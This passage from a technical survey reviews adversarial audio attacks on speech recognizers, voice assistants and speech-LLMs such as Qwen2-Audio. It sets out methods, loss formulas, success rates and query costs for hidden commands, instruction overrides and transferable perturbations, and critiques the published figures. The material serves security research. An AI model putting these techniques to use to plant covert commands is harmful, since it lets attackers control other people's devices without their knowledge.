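Newer voice systems often connect a speech encoder to a large language model, so that a user can ask questions about a recording or give spoken instructions. Qwen2-Audio, an open model that several groups have attacked, joins Whisper's large encoder to a seven-billion-parameter language model. *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses full access to Qwen2-Audio's weights to extend the silencing attack to it and to IBM's Granite-Speech. A 0.64-second sound,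 long enough for Whisper medium, silenced Qwen2-Audio on none of the test clips. A 1.6-second sound silenced it on about 95% of them, and a 3.2-second sound on almost all.

The 3.2-second sound silenced 98.5% of clips on Granite-Speech when the model took the most likely next word each time, but only 46% when it used beam search, with settings that favoured longer answers. The sound's length also makes the attack harder to use against live speech, since few people wait three seconds before speaking to a device.

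Ma and colleagues could also make the sound override the user's instruction. When they told Qwen2-Audio to translate English speech into French, it transcribed the speech in English instead, with a word error rate of 6.3%, close to its 5.2% when they asked for a transcript. Another sound, designed to suppress women's speech, silenced 92.2% of women's clips but also 14.7% of men's. One designed to suppress men's speech silenced only 71.2% of men's clips. All these tests used files with the sound placed before the speech.

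Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, added a perturbation over the speech and attacked Qwen2-Audio without using the language model's weights. They first synthesized a recording of the target phrase and ran it through the encoder $E$, which turned it into a sequence of vectors $H_1, \dots, H_L$. They then searched for one perturbation that made the encoder produce nearly the same sequence for any speech:

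$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_x \left[ \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big(1 - \cos\big(E(x+\delta)_i,\, H_i\big)\Big) \right] \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le 0.02$$

The loss reaches zero when every vector points in the same direction as its target, because the cosine is then 1. The language model then receives roughly what it would have received if the person had spoken the target phrase. Because the search doesn't run back through the language model, it was 3.7 times as fast as one that did. At the reported speed, the full search of 30,000 steps would take about an hour on one graphics card.

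Ziv and colleagues tested three phrases on 1,000 clips from each of three collections of unfamiliar speech. They counted a success only if the output matched the phrase exactly after minor clean-up, though they also accepted similar spellings of "Hey Qwen". The average success rate was 92.6% for "unlock the door", 91.5% for "I will delete your data" and 72.8% for "Hey Qwen". Random noise never produced any of the phrases. The experiment tested only the model's output and did not connect it to a door lock or any other device.

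They argue that many companies use the same open encoder, so one perturbation could threaten several products whose language models are secret. However, they tested only Qwen2-Audio, and only with audio files. A company that retrained the encoder might disrupt the match. The search includes no random delays or room echoes, and it ties each moment of the target phrase to a fixed moment of the recording, so a perturbation that starts late could fail.

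In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025) played their attacks through the air from a laptop, recorded them on an iPhone 15, and gave the recordings to Qwen2-Audio. The search for an effective noise included random shifts in time, random added noise and random gaps in the frequency spectrum. With all three, a four-second noise made the model output the target phrase in all ten of its answers. When the search left out the gaps, the noise never produced the phrase. But the laptop played the noise by itself, so this was a hidden command in a finished recording, and it does not show that an attacker can replace what someone is saying.

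Their second attack did compete with speech. It used only the encoder and pushed its output as far as possible from the output for the original speech:

$$\max_\delta \; \lVert E(x+\delta) - E(x) \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

They computed one noise from 100 LibriSpeech clips and first tested it digitally on 2,000 others. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, five times the amplitude limit that Ziv and colleagues used, the word error rate was 55%, compared with 21% for random noise of similar strength. Both rates are measured against the model's transcripts of the clean clips. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the rates were 28% for the computed noise and 21% for random noise.

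For the over-the-air test, they played the louder noise alongside 25 recorded speech clips and generated four answers for each. With the noise, "Peter, crouching in the front seat, saw nothing" became "Peter, look at the front of this dino". They measured the effect by perplexity, which is 1 when a model gives every word it writes a probability of 1 and rises as those probabilities fall. The average perplexity was about 1 for clean speech, 3 with random noise and 14 with the adversarial noise. It was still 12 when they instructed the model to ignore background noise.

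Perplexity measures damage only indirectly, since a model's confidence does not always match its accuracy. The scores also varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 17 for the adversarial noise, so a few very bad transcripts may account for much of the average. Still, the gap between adversarial and random noise suggests that one prepared sound can disrupt speech in a real room, even speech it was not computed for. Making the model write chosen words in place of live speech is harder, and the playback test did not attempt it.

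## Can an attack be built by querying a closed system?

Almost every attack described so far needed the target's weights. Companies that sell speech recognition keep theirs secret, but anyone who pays can submit audio and see the output. The attacks that work this way differ in how much information they need from each output.

### Searching with scores

In *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (2018), Taori, Kamsetty and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech without using its weights. They did use the scores it gives each letter in each frame to compute the CTC loss for the phrase they wanted. From each query they could therefore tell how close the audio was to producing that phrase, but not how to change the audio to get closer.

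The search starts with a genetic algorithm. The program makes many copies of the clip, adds random noise to each and ranks them by loss. It then combines pairs of high-ranking copies, taking about half of each new clip's samples from one and half from the other, and adds some fresh noise. If the best score stops improving, the program adds noise more often to get the search moving again.

Once the transcript is within two characters of the target, only a few places in the clip still need to change, and random noise is a poor way to find them. The program then estimates the gradient by nudging one sample at a time:

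$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\ell(x + h\,e_i) - \ell(x)}{h}$$

Here $x + h\,e_i$ is the clip with sample $i$ raised by a small amount $h$. A five-second clip has 80,000 samples, so a full estimate would take 80,000 queries per step. Taori and colleagues nudged only 100 randomly chosen samples per step.

The attack was tested on 100 Common Voice clips, each with a random two-word target. Within 3,000 generations, DeepSpeech transcribed 35% of them as the exact target. On average, the final transcript differed from the target by 2.3 characters, which the paper reports as 89.25% similarity. Its formula divides that distance by the length of the original transcript, which must have averaged about 21 characters. Two common English words are probably about half as long, so roughly a fifth of the target was still wrong.

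Zheng and colleagues estimate that this attack takes about 300,000 queries, which matches 100 queries in each of 3,000 generations. When they ran it with up to 200,000 queries per clip, it succeeded on 3 of 30 clips. A later attack that also uses DeepSpeech's scores succeeded on 19 of 30.

This search needs a score for the attacker's target phrase, which commercial services don't return. Google's confidence value applies only to the text the service transcribed. If the service transcribes a song as "play it again" with 92% confidence, the attacker learns nothing about how close the song is to being transcribed as "open the door".

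### Devil's Whisper: training a copy on the target's answers

Chen and colleagues' *Devil's Whisper* uses its queries to train a substitute model, which can then be attacked with gradients. Copying a whole commercial recognizer would take far too much data, so the substitute copies only how each service handles ten short commands.

The team recorded the commands with speech synthesizers, sped up or slowed down the recordings, added noise, and submitted them to the service. They kept the recordings that the service still transcribed correctly and with high confidence. Services differ in which distorted recordings they can transcribe, so the kept clips reflect how that particular service behaves. The team mixed these clips with about seven hours of ordinary speech and used the mixture to train a small Kaldi model, the substitute. Collecting the clips took about 1,500 queries of 25 seconds each,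 or over ten hours of audio, of which the team kept about 4.6 hours.

The carrier is a song, as in CommanderSong. The attacker first alters it to fool a large open Kaldi model, continues on the substitute, then returns to the large model, and so on. The large model supplies most of the general sound of the command, and the substitute adjusts it to the target service. Each step also keeps part of the direction of earlier steps:

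$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla J(x_t)}{\lVert \nabla J(x_t) \rVert_1}$$

$J$ is the loss for the target command, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old direction $g_t$ remains. The accumulated direction varies less from step to step, which tends to make the resulting attack work better on other models.

At intervals, the attacker submits the current song to the real service. If the transcript contains $s$ words that match or sound like the command, the interval shrinks to $1/(s+1)$ of its starting length, so most queries go to songs that are already close to producing the command. In one run against Amazon's transcription service, the transcript changed from "I don't" to "notification" and then to the target, "clear notification".

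The table shows how many of ten commands worked on each target, first with songs made on the large open model alone and then with the substitute added.

| Target | Open model alone | With the substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Google transcription, phone-call model | 10 | 10 |
| Google transcription, command model | 0 | 10 |
| Microsoft transcription | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon transcription | 1 | 4 |
| IBM transcription | 3 | 10 |
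| Google Assistant (phone) | 4 | 10 |
| Google Home | 4 | 9 |
| Microsoft Cortana (phone) | 2 | 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 0 | 10 |
| IBM, recorded through the air | 3 | 10 |

The first five rows are tests on audio files, and the last five are tests through a loudspeaker. IBM had no voice assistant, so the team recorded the songs on a phone and sent the recordings to IBM's transcription service. The paper's headline success rate of 98% comes from the last five rows, which total 49 successes out of 50. Leaving out IBM would hardly change it.

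The 98% comes from a generous rule, which counted a command as successful if at least one altered song made the device obey it at least twice in up to 30 plays. A song that works one time in ten would have an 82% chance of passing that test in 30 independent plays. Chen and colleagues also report that 38 of the 50 commands worked in more than a third of the plays. A separate comparison is a better guide to how often a single play would work. They played one song for each of eight commands ten times, from 5 to 15 centimetres away, and the devices obeyed 46 of the 80 plays (58%).

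Few of the tests were at longer range. A song carrying a command to turn off a light worked on the Echo at up to 2 metres, and one carrying a command to open a website worked on Cortana at up to half a metre. The songs played at 65 to 75 dB, with background noise of about 50 dB.

In the eight-command comparison, mixing a spoken command into the song at about the same SNR as the crafted songs worked on only 9 of 80 plays, all for one command. When the team made the mixed command loud enough to match the crafted songs' success on the devices, 43% of listeners could make out more than half of it on first hearing. No listener could do this with the crafted songs, though 16% thought they heard someone talking.

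Chen and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of the attack. The first used only the substitute model, trained on about five times as much of the target's output. The second used both models but no training on the target's answers. In each test, one of four commands worked on Google's transcription service and none worked on Google Home. The full attack had succeeded with all four on the transcription service, though four commands is a small sample.

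The attack has to start over for each service and each set of commands, and it assumes that a company's transcription service resembles the recognizer in its devices. That assumption apparently didn't hold for Amazon, whose transcription service missed some of the commands even in plain synthesized speech, while the Echo recognized them all.

### Occam: searching with only the final text

Zheng and colleagues wanted an attack that would work on a service that returns no confidence value. Occam uses only one fact from each answer, whether the text or name is exactly the one the attacker wants. If $x$ is the original clip and $t$ the target, the search minimizes

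$$L(x') = \begin{cases} \lVert x' - x \rVert & \text{if } f(x') = t \\ +\infty & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

An attacker who starts from the original clip gets a value of infinity for practically every small change, so the results don't show which direction to search. Occam instead starts with audio that already produces the answer the attacker wants. For speech recognition this is a synthesized voice reading the command, and for speaker recognition it is a recording of the person to impersonate. The search then moves that audio toward the original while checking that the answer stays the same.

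The attacker can start with a binary search between the carrier, say a song, and the command. Suppose an even blend of the two is still transcribed as "open the door", but a blend with three-quarters song isn't. The attacker then tries five-eighths song and keeps halving the gap. Within a few queries, this reaches the edge of the region where the service returns the target.

From there, the search takes random steps. Each new candidate comes from a normal distribution:

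$$x'_{\text{new}} \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x' + \mu(x - x'),\; \sigma^2 C\big)$$

The mean of the candidates lies slightly closer to the original than the current clip does, $\sigma$ sets the size of the random step, and $C$ controls how much each sample varies. The program discards any candidate that is farther from the original than the current clip, without using a query. It submits the rest and moves to a candidate if the service still returns the target. After each success, it adjusts $C$ to take larger steps in directions that have worked. This is a form of CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a method for optimizing without a gradient.

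CMA-ES alone works poorly on audio because a clip has nearly 100,000 samples, and a random change to all of them at once usually makes something worse. Occam therefore divides the samples into groups and changes one group at a time, keeping the others at their best values so far. It can group neighbouring samples, random samples, or samples whose values in $C$ are similar or different, and it favours whichever grouping has recently made the most progress. It also occasionally tests whether twice or half as many groups would work better.

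Occam had a 100% success rate on all five transcription services because its search starts with audio that already works and never moves to audio that fails. Five other decision-only attacks that Zheng and colleagues tried also scored 100%, for the same reason. A more useful comparison is how close each attack's audio came to the original, measured by signal-to-noise ratio, where higher is closer. Occam averaged 14.4 dB, and the other five averaged 6 to 9 dB.

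In a second listening test, thirty volunteers heard Occam clips made at different SNRs, ten at each level. On first hearing, they made out more than half of the hidden command 44% of the time at 6 dB, 26% at 10 dB and 7% at 14 dB.

Zheng and colleagues also ran Devil's Whisper on the same five services, with ten commands on each. All ten Occam clips worked on every service, so the table gives only their SNR.

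| Transcription service | Occam, average SNR | Devil's Whisper, successes | Devil's Whisper, average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 15.3 dB | 5 of 10 | 9.1 dB |
| Microsoft | 10.7 dB | 8 of 10 | 9.9 dB |
| Alibaba | 17.8 dB | 3 of 10 | 8.2 dB |
| Tencent | 16.7 dB | 4 of 10 | 9.6 dB |
| iFlytek | 11.2 dB | 7 of 10 | 9.3 dB |

When Zheng and colleagues reran Devil's Whisper, it succeeded with 27 of 50 commands (54%), far below the 100% that Chen and colleagues had reported on Google and Microsoft. The gap is partly explained by a change to the method. Zheng and colleagues had to skip the confidence filter on Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek, which return only text, and the attack succeeded with 14 of 30 commands there. They kept the filter on Google and Microsoft, but the attack still succeeded with only 13 of 20. The commands were different, and both companies may have updated their models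 after the original tests in October 2019. The rerun is good evidence that the original figure doesn't carry over to other services and dates.

The comparison with Devil's Whisper is weaker evidence that Occam is the better attack. Devil's Whisper starts from the song and can fail to reach the command, whereas Occam starts from the command. Occam also used about 30,000 queries per clip (10,000 on Google), about 20 times as many as Devil's Whisper used to build a substitute model for ten commands.

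The listening test that compared the two attacks gave Occam a further advantage, because Occam's clips came from searches of 200,000 queries, nearly seven times the usual number. On average over the five services, listeners recognized more than half of the command on first hearing in 9% of Occam's clips, roughly the same as the figure of about 10% for Devil's Whisper. Occam's rate was 3% for Alibaba and 16% for Microsoft.

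Occam needed about 10,000 queries per target person to attack speaker recognition. It reached 14.3 dB on Microsoft's identification service, 13.3 dB on Microsoft's verification service (which requires fixed sentences) and 13.8 dB on the verification service of Jingdong, a Chinese retailer. All ten attempts on each service succeeded. The attacker needs one recording that the service already accepts as the target person, which Zheng and colleagues suggest taking from a public video. The attacker could submit that recording directly, so Occam's version only helps if a person might also listen to the file and would recognize the target's voice.

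Occam's clips are fragile, probably because the search leaves them at the edge of the region where the service gives the target answer. On Alibaba's service, averaging each sample with its immediate neighbours cut the success rate from 10 out of 10 to 2 out of 10. Converting the clips to a lower sampling rate and back cut it to zero.

### PhantomSound: using the words that come back

*PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) cuts the number of queries by using the text of the transcript as well as whether it matches the target.

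Image and speech services can respond differently to mixed inputs. Google's image service still gave an answer (89% cat) for a blend of a cat picture and a dog picture, but Google's transcription service returned nothing for a mix of recordings of "stop" and "backward". An attacker who gradually changes one command into another may therefore have to pass through mixtures that return no transcription, with no feedback to guide the search.

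Guo and colleagues avoided the gap by moving in small steps that each yield some text. They cut recorded speech into fragments of 50 to 300 milliseconds, which they call phonemes, although they make the cuts at random. Their program adds a fragment and some noise to the original command and submits the result. If the new transcript needs fewer character changes to become the target, the program keeps the fragment and adds another. In their example, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", then "back what" and finally "backward".

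The result is usually too loud, so a second stage makes it quieter. It tries random changes $\mu_q$, notes whether each one loses the target answer, and combines them into an estimated direction:

$$\nabla L(x) \approx \sum_{q=1}^{Q} s_q\, \mu_q, \qquad s_q = \begin{cases} +1 & \text{if } f(x + \sigma\mu_q) \ne t \\ -1 & \text{if } f(x+\sigma\mu_q) = t \end{cases}$$

Moving against this direction keeps the clip away from changes that stop the system from producing the target output. Each estimate takes $Q$ queries, and earlier methods used it for only one small step. PhantomSound keeps moving in the same direction until a step fails, and only then makes a new estimate.

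On four commercial services, PhantomSound needed about 300 queries to make a transcript wrong and about 1,500 to produce a chosen transcript. The targeted version succeeded 68% of the time. The 1,500 figure is an average over only four pairs of commands, such as turning "turn right" into "turn left", and excludes failed attempts, so an attacker would need more queries in total. For example, the search never found a clip that turned "call mom" into "call 911" on Google's or IBM's service. The inputs were short commands, most of them a single word, and Guo and colleagues say the attack can't substantially change a long sentence.

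PhantomSound played five targeted clips over the air, five times each, from 50 centimetres away. The clips worked in 11 of 25 plays on Google Home, 12 on Google Assistant, and 16 each on Cortana and the Echo. The paper compares these results with 9 or 10 successes out of 10 for Devil's Whisper, but PhantomSound's figures are successful plays, whereas Devil's Whisper's are commands that worked at least twice in 30 plays. Counted by plays, the success rates are close, at 55% for PhantomSound and 58% for Devil's Whisper in its eight-command comparison, although Devil's Whisper was played from much closer.

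Guo and colleagues designed the attack so that an attacker could record a person's command, prepare a sound within minutes, and play it over the person's voice the next time they speak. The attack worked less well this way, with an average success rate on devices of about 45% even when any wrong transcript counted as a success. The rate dropped steadily as the sound got further out of sync with the voice.

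### What the queries cost

Guo and colleagues list prices of $0.024 per minute of audio for Google and $0.016 for Microsoft, and measured average response times of 0.29 and 0.58 seconds. These figures allow a rough estimate of each attack's cost and duration, assuming six-second clips (about 100,000 samples) for Occam and one-second clips for PhantomSound. The estimate for Taori and colleagues' attack assumes a service that returned the scores DeepSpeech does, which none of these services did.

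| Attack | Queries | Audio submitted | Fee | Time spent waiting for answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taori and colleagues, one five-second clip | 300,000 | 25,000 minutes | $400–600 | 24–48 hours |
| Occam, one clip | 30,000 | 3,000 minutes | $48–72 | 2.4–4.8 hours |
| Devil's Whisper, ten commands | 2,500 | 725 minutes | $12–17 | 12–24 minutes |
| PhantomSound, one clip | 1,500 | 25 minutes | $0.40–0.60 | 7–15 minutes |

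The row for Devil's Whisper includes 100 extra queries per command for testing songs, the number Guo and colleagues assumed. It leaves out the time to train the substitute and compute the songs. The waiting times are probably too low for the longer clips, since the team measured them on short commands. A service that bills a minimum length per request would charge more.

Slow responses hinder an attacker more than high prices do. Amazon's service took 26 seconds to answer each query because the audio file first had to pass through Amazon's storage system. At that speed, a targeted PhantomSound clip took about nine hours, and 30,000 queries would take nine days. The "5 minutes" and "25 minutes" in PhantomSound's abstract refer to billed audio, not the time an attacker waits.

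The paper's claimed 93.1% cost reduction is also potentially misleading because it compares PhantomSound's untargeted attack with Devil's Whisper, which aims for a chosen command. When both attacks are targeted, the reduction is 65.5%.

These costs would not stop a determined attacker, but a provider might notice the queries, since Occam sends thousands of nearly identical clips and PhantomSound sends hundreds. Removing confidence values, which Zheng and colleagues mention as an easy defence, would hinder Devil's Whisper but not Occam or PhantomSound.

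### Query attacks from 2026

Recent work has moved the search away from the waveform. *Scores Know Bobs Voice* (2026) attacks speaker recognizers that return a similarity score between a submitted clip and the victim's voice. One version tries a batch of random changes to the waveform, uses the scores to estimate which direction to move in, and repeats, so the number of queries is the batch size times the number of steps. Another version searches a much shorter list of numbers that a decoder turns into speech. Each batch should give a better estimate because there are fewer numbers to adjust, which is also why Occam works on one group of samples at a time. The generated speech is probably closer to a cloned voice than to a perturbed recording.

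*Generative Testing of Automated Speech Recognition Systems* (Wilbrand Peña, Weißl and Stocco, 2026) applies a similar method to speech recognition. It blends the internal representations that a speech synthesizer uses for individual speech sounds, and searches for blends that still sound natural but cause transcription errors. It reports a 98% success rate without access to gradients. That rate counts errors of any kind, and PhantomSound found that causing any error takes far fewer queries than producing a chosen sentence.

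The attacks above that made a named commercial service recognize chosen words date from 2019 to 2023, and such attacks can stop working within months. Songs that Chen and colleagues had made for other devices also fooled Apple's Siri in January 2019, but no longer did by July.

Other researchers avoid querying the target, as Zheng and colleagues did in their loudspeaker attack on voice assistants. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) describes altered speech that caused transcription errors on four commercial services, including iFlytek's.

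## Can an attack work without querying its target?

Occam and Devil's Whisper need to query a service more than a thousand times. An attacker who can't do that can distort a real spoken command in ways that tend not to affect recognition, or build an adversarial example on a model they own and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also fools the target.

### Scrambling a command that the recognizer can still read

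Abdullah, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems*, started from a recording of a command and distorted it until it sounded like noise. They relied on the information that feature extraction discards. The Fourier transform describes each frequency $k$ in a frame by two numbers, $a_k$ and $b_k$. Together these determine how strong the frequency is and where in its cycle the wave starts, which is called its phase. Recognizers usually keep only the strength:

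$$|X_k| = \sqrt{a_k^2 + b_k^2}$$

The pairs (3, 4), (5, 0) and (0, −5) all have a strength of 5, so the recognizer can't tell them apart. Playing a frame backwards also leaves every strength unchanged. A frame with the samples 1, 2, 0, 0 has strengths of 3, 2.24, 1 and 2.24 at its four frequencies, and the reversed frame 0, 0, 2, 1 has the same strengths.

The team used four kinds of distortion, alone or in combination. One reverses the sound within very short stretches, which leaves jagged joins that people hear as noise. Another keeps each frequency's strength but gives it a random phase. This worked less well than reversal, because the attacker doesn't know how the target sets up its Fourier transform. The team also added loud tones above the range of speech. These distract a listener, but the recognizer's low-pass filter removes them. They also sped the command up, since recognizers process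 fast speech better than people do.

Abdullah and colleagues probably overstate the similarity when they describe the features of the distorted and original commands as virtually identical. Reversal preserves the strength of each frequency exactly only when the reversed stretch matches the recognizer's frame. The stretches in this attack were much shorter than a typical 20-millisecond frame, so their contributions to the frame add up differently after reversal. Each recognizer also had its own limit beyond which it rejected a clip as too scrambled, which would not have happened if the features had stayed the same.

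The program makes each distorted clip in a fraction of a second, without any feedback from the target. The attacker still uses a few queries to choose among the clips, submitting a batch and keeping the most distorted one that the target transcribes correctly. This took fewer than ten queries for the commercial systems. An attacker with no access to the target could probably skip this step by using a milder distortion, because a recognizer that accepted one scrambled clip also accepted less scrambled versions of it. However, people could then understand the command more easily.

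### Ten speech recognizers and two speaker models

The team tested ten speech recognizers, five online services (from Google, Microsoft's Bing, IBM, Houndify and Wit.ai) and five run on the team's own computers. They used four short phrases for most of these. The success rate was 100% in the sense that at least one distorted version of every phrase worked on every recognizer. In a batch of 20 clips per phrase, about 80% worked.

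For the over-the-air test, they played clips through a loudspeaker to a microphone one foot (30 centimetres) away and submitted the recordings to seven of the recognizers. For six of these, they used the most distorted working clip of each of four phrases. Google and Bing transcribed all four clips correctly, Houndify and IBM three, and Wit.ai two. A version of Kaldi with a neural network at first transcribed none, and its reported score of four out of four must refer to the milder clips that the team then substituted. Without those substitutes, 16 of the 24 attempts on the six recognizers worked. In a separate test with randomly chosen clips, DeepSpeech transcribed all 15. The microphone stood in for a voice assistant, so the test didn't show that a real one would obey.

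The team tested two speaker models, Microsoft's Azure identification and verification services, using only audio files. They distorted recordings of six people for each service, and both services still recognized every speaker. This attack can't make one person sound like another. It needs a recording of the victim, who must be saying the required phrase if the target is the verification service. The distortion only stops bystanders from understanding the recording.

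The team ran no listening test. They argued that a small study would be error-prone and redundant, because research on hearing already shows that people struggle to interpret discontinuous sound. That research makes it plausible that the commands are hard to understand, but it doesn't show how many people would understand a particular clip. The team, who already knew the words, picked the final clips by ear. People nearby would hear a harsh noise, even if they didn't recognize it as speech.

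A defender can't easily train a recognizer to reject these clips if their features resemble those of ordinary speech. Software that discards non-speech audio didn't help either, because it correctly located the speech in all 36 clips the team tried. The paper counts DeepSpeech as evidence that the attack also beats recognizers with no hand-designed signal processing, but it describes DeepSpeech as working from spectrograms, which normally leave out phase. Wav2vec 2.0 learns its features from the raw waveform and could in principle use phase, so the results may not carry over to it.

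Kenansville, a later signal-processing attack, ruins transcripts without choosing what they will say.

### Why an attack on one recognizer rarely fools another

Attacks on image classifiers often transfer between networks with quite different designs. In their survey of attacks on speech systems, *SoK: The Faults in our ASRs*, Abdullah, Warren and colleagues (2020) tested whether the same was true of speech recognizers. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech on the same data with the same settings, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights. They took 98 clips that every copy transcribed correctly and used Carlini and Wagner's attack on one copy to hide 11 different phrases in them.

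This produced 17,243 adversarial examples, including louder ones that the first copy transcribed with high confidence. None of them made another copy produce the target phrase, even among its ten most likely transcripts. The result was the same when the team trained copies with identical seeds. About 240,000 high-confidence examples made with projected gradient descent also failed to transfer.

These totals overstate the number of independent tests, because the 98 clips and 11 phrases make only 1,078 combinations and the team kept many versions from the same search. Still, failure on every combination is strong evidence against transfer for this method and recognizer.

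Examples could transfer when the target phrase was close to what the speaker had said. The team used the recognizer's second most likely transcript of the original clip as the target. For "Mary had a little lamb", that might be "Mary belittled a lamb". Quiet examples transferred 6.5% of the time, and louder, high-confidence ones 40%. With the third most likely transcript as the target, the rates were 3% and 31%.

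According to the team, graphics cards introduce small random differences during training, so two copies end up with different decision boundaries even when everything else matches. An attacker would have to reproduce that randomness as well as the settings. This explains how copies with the same seed could differ, but not why the difference mattered so much, since separately trained image classifiers also differ and attacks still transfer between them.

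The near-miss results suggest that how much the attack must change the transcript matters more. Producing an unrelated sentence requires many changes in the right order, and an attack developed on only one network can rely on weaknesses specific to that network for each change. If each of the 13 characters in "open the door" (counting spaces) independently had an 80% chance of transferring to another model, the whole phrase would transfer about 5% of the time. An attacker who only wants a wrong transcript doesn't face this problem, which may be why Houdini's clips could garble the output of Google Voice.

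### Putting the command's sound into a song

NI-Occam, which Zheng and colleagues ran on voice assistants in 2021, also uses a single model but has a different search objective. They reasoned that every recognizer must respond to the sounds of a real spoken command, so an example that contains those sounds should transfer better. Their method draws on model inversion, which reconstructs an input from a network's output.

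They passed a clean recording of the command through Kaldi and noted the sequence of speech-sound states, $y$, as CommanderSong does. They then added strong random noise $z$ to a song $x$ and searched for an altered song $x^*$ that would make Kaldi produce the same sequence:

$$\min_{x^*} \; J(z + x^*,\, y) \quad \text{such that} \quad \lVert x - x^* \rVert_\infty < \epsilon$$

$J$ measures how far Kaldi's output is from the command's sequence. The noise starts out strong enough to drown out much of the song, so the search has to rebuild the command without relying on the song's own sounds. The noise then fades as the search proceeds. Zheng and colleagues expected the result to survive playback for the same reason that ordinary speech does.

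They tried ten commands on five assistants, playing the songs from about 15 centimetres away in a quiet laboratory. The table compares NI-Occam with the plain mixture of song and spoken command that they used in their listening test.

| Assistant | NI-Occam, commands obeyed | Plain mixture, commands obeyed |
|---|---|---|
| Apple Siri | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| iFlytek | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Microsoft Cortana | 6 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
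| Google Assistant | 4 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Amazon Echo | 4 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

NI-Occam had an average success rate of 52% at 9.65 dB, compared with 20% for plain mixing at 7 dB. Half of plain mixing's successes came from Siri, so on Siri NI-Occam mostly makes the command harder for people to hear, while on the other four devices it also makes the command work more often. On a larger set of 60 commands, the success rate was 71.7%.

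Listeners made out the command in only 6.4% of clips after one hearing, but they noticed signs of the alteration. They described most of the clips as noisy and thought they heard someone talking in about 29% of them.

### Building one attack on four recognizers

In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) combined a real spoken command with four small open recognizers from Nvidia's NeMo collection. Two of them, ContextNet and Citrinet, are convolutional networks, which are good at picking out short patterns in sound. The other two, both called Conformer, use transformers, which can relate any moment of a clip to any other.

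The search doesn't start from silence. The program synthesizes the command, tries it at different points in a song, and finds the quietest level at which all four models still transcribe it. It then refines this faint command on each model in turn. If $\delta_0$ is the perturbation at the start of a round and $\delta_i$ is the version adjusted for model $i$, the update for model $j$ is

$$\delta_j = \delta_0 - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{j} \sum_{i=0}^{j-1} \nabla \mathcal{L}(x,\, \delta_i + \sigma,\, t,\, f_j)$$

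Here $x$ is the song, $t$ is the target command, $\sigma$ is random noise and $\alpha$ is the step size. The second model's update therefore depends on the version that suits the first, and so on for the later models. At the end of each round, the program averages the four versions, mixes in some of the old perturbation, and shuffles the order of the models.

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ has three parts:

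$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_a + c_1 \left\lVert \frac{\delta}{x} \right\rVert_2 + c_2 \,\lVert M(x+\delta) - M(x_t) \rVert_2$$

$\mathcal{L}_a$ measures how far the model is from transcribing the clip as the command. The middle term penalizes noise relative to the song's loudness at each moment, so loud passages can hide more of it. $M$ computes MFCC features, and the last term pushes the clip's features toward those of the spoken command $x_t$. The program keeps only clips that fool all four models. A full run takes about ten minutes on one graphics card.

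The attack worked for all ten commands on the transcription services of Microsoft, Tencent, Alibaba and OpenAI, with an average SNR of 21.9 dB, while Carlini and Wagner's examples worked for none. It also worked for all ten on each of 16 open recognizers and, in a separate test, on Whisper large-v3. In the over-the-air test, the team played clips about 10 centimetres from an iPhone 13 and an Amazon Echo Dot in a quiet office, and compared the results with those of NI-Occam and KENKU, an attack that uses a few queries to tune its settings.

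| Attack | Siri | Alexa | Average SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| NI-Occam | 4 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8.4 dB |
| KENKU | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 12.7 dB |
| Fang and colleagues | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 15.8 dB |

NI-Occam's combined result on Siri and Amazon's device was 9 out of 20, close to the 10 out of 20 that Zheng and colleagues had reported three years earlier. Five researchers worked on both papers, so this was not an independent replication, but it does suggest that newer hardware and software had not made NI-Occam much less effective.

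The 100% success rate is generous because it counts a command as successful if any of its ten clips worked in up to three plays. On average, 6.6 of the ten did. A single play therefore worked between 22% of the time (if each successful clip worked on only one play in three) and 66% (if it worked every time). An attacker who couldn't test the clips in advance wouldn't know which ones to use and might have to play them all.

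The SNRs for the online services also depend on choosing clips after testing them. In a test of 20 further commands, all hidden in the same song, the SNR for one command ranged from 18.5 dB on Microsoft's and Alibaba's services to 27.5 dB on OpenAI's. The team must have reported different clips for different services, presumably the one with the highest SNR that worked on each. They didn't query the services while building the clips, but an attacker would need to query them to make the same choice. A sensible attacker with only one attempt would pick a clip with a lower SNR.

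Thirty-eight people listened to the clips, first through laptop speakers and then through noise-cancelling headphones. After one hearing, they recognized 3% of the commands through the speakers and 15% through the headphones, perhaps partly because they had already heard the clips. They rated only 13% of the clips as normal through the speakers, compared with 93% of unaltered songs.

The clips were also much less fragile than Occam's. On Alibaba's service, all ten commands still worked after neighbouring samples were averaged, a defence that had defeated most of Occam's clips. A clip that has to satisfy four models probably sits well inside the region that each one accepts. A defence that flags disagreements between the transcripts of several recognizers also failed, because the clips fooled all the recognizers.

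Using several models helped, but it doesn't seem to be the main reason the attack transferred. The average success rate was 81% with one model, 99% with two and 100% with four, and using four also allowed quieter perturbations. Abdullah, Warren and colleagues got no transfer from one model when they started from ordinary speech and pushed it toward an unrelated sentence. Starting from a real command probably explains much of the difference, since any good recognizer can already pick out some faint speech. Testing the faint command before any refinement would show how much of the difference this explains.

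### Does shared pretraining explain which attacks transfer?

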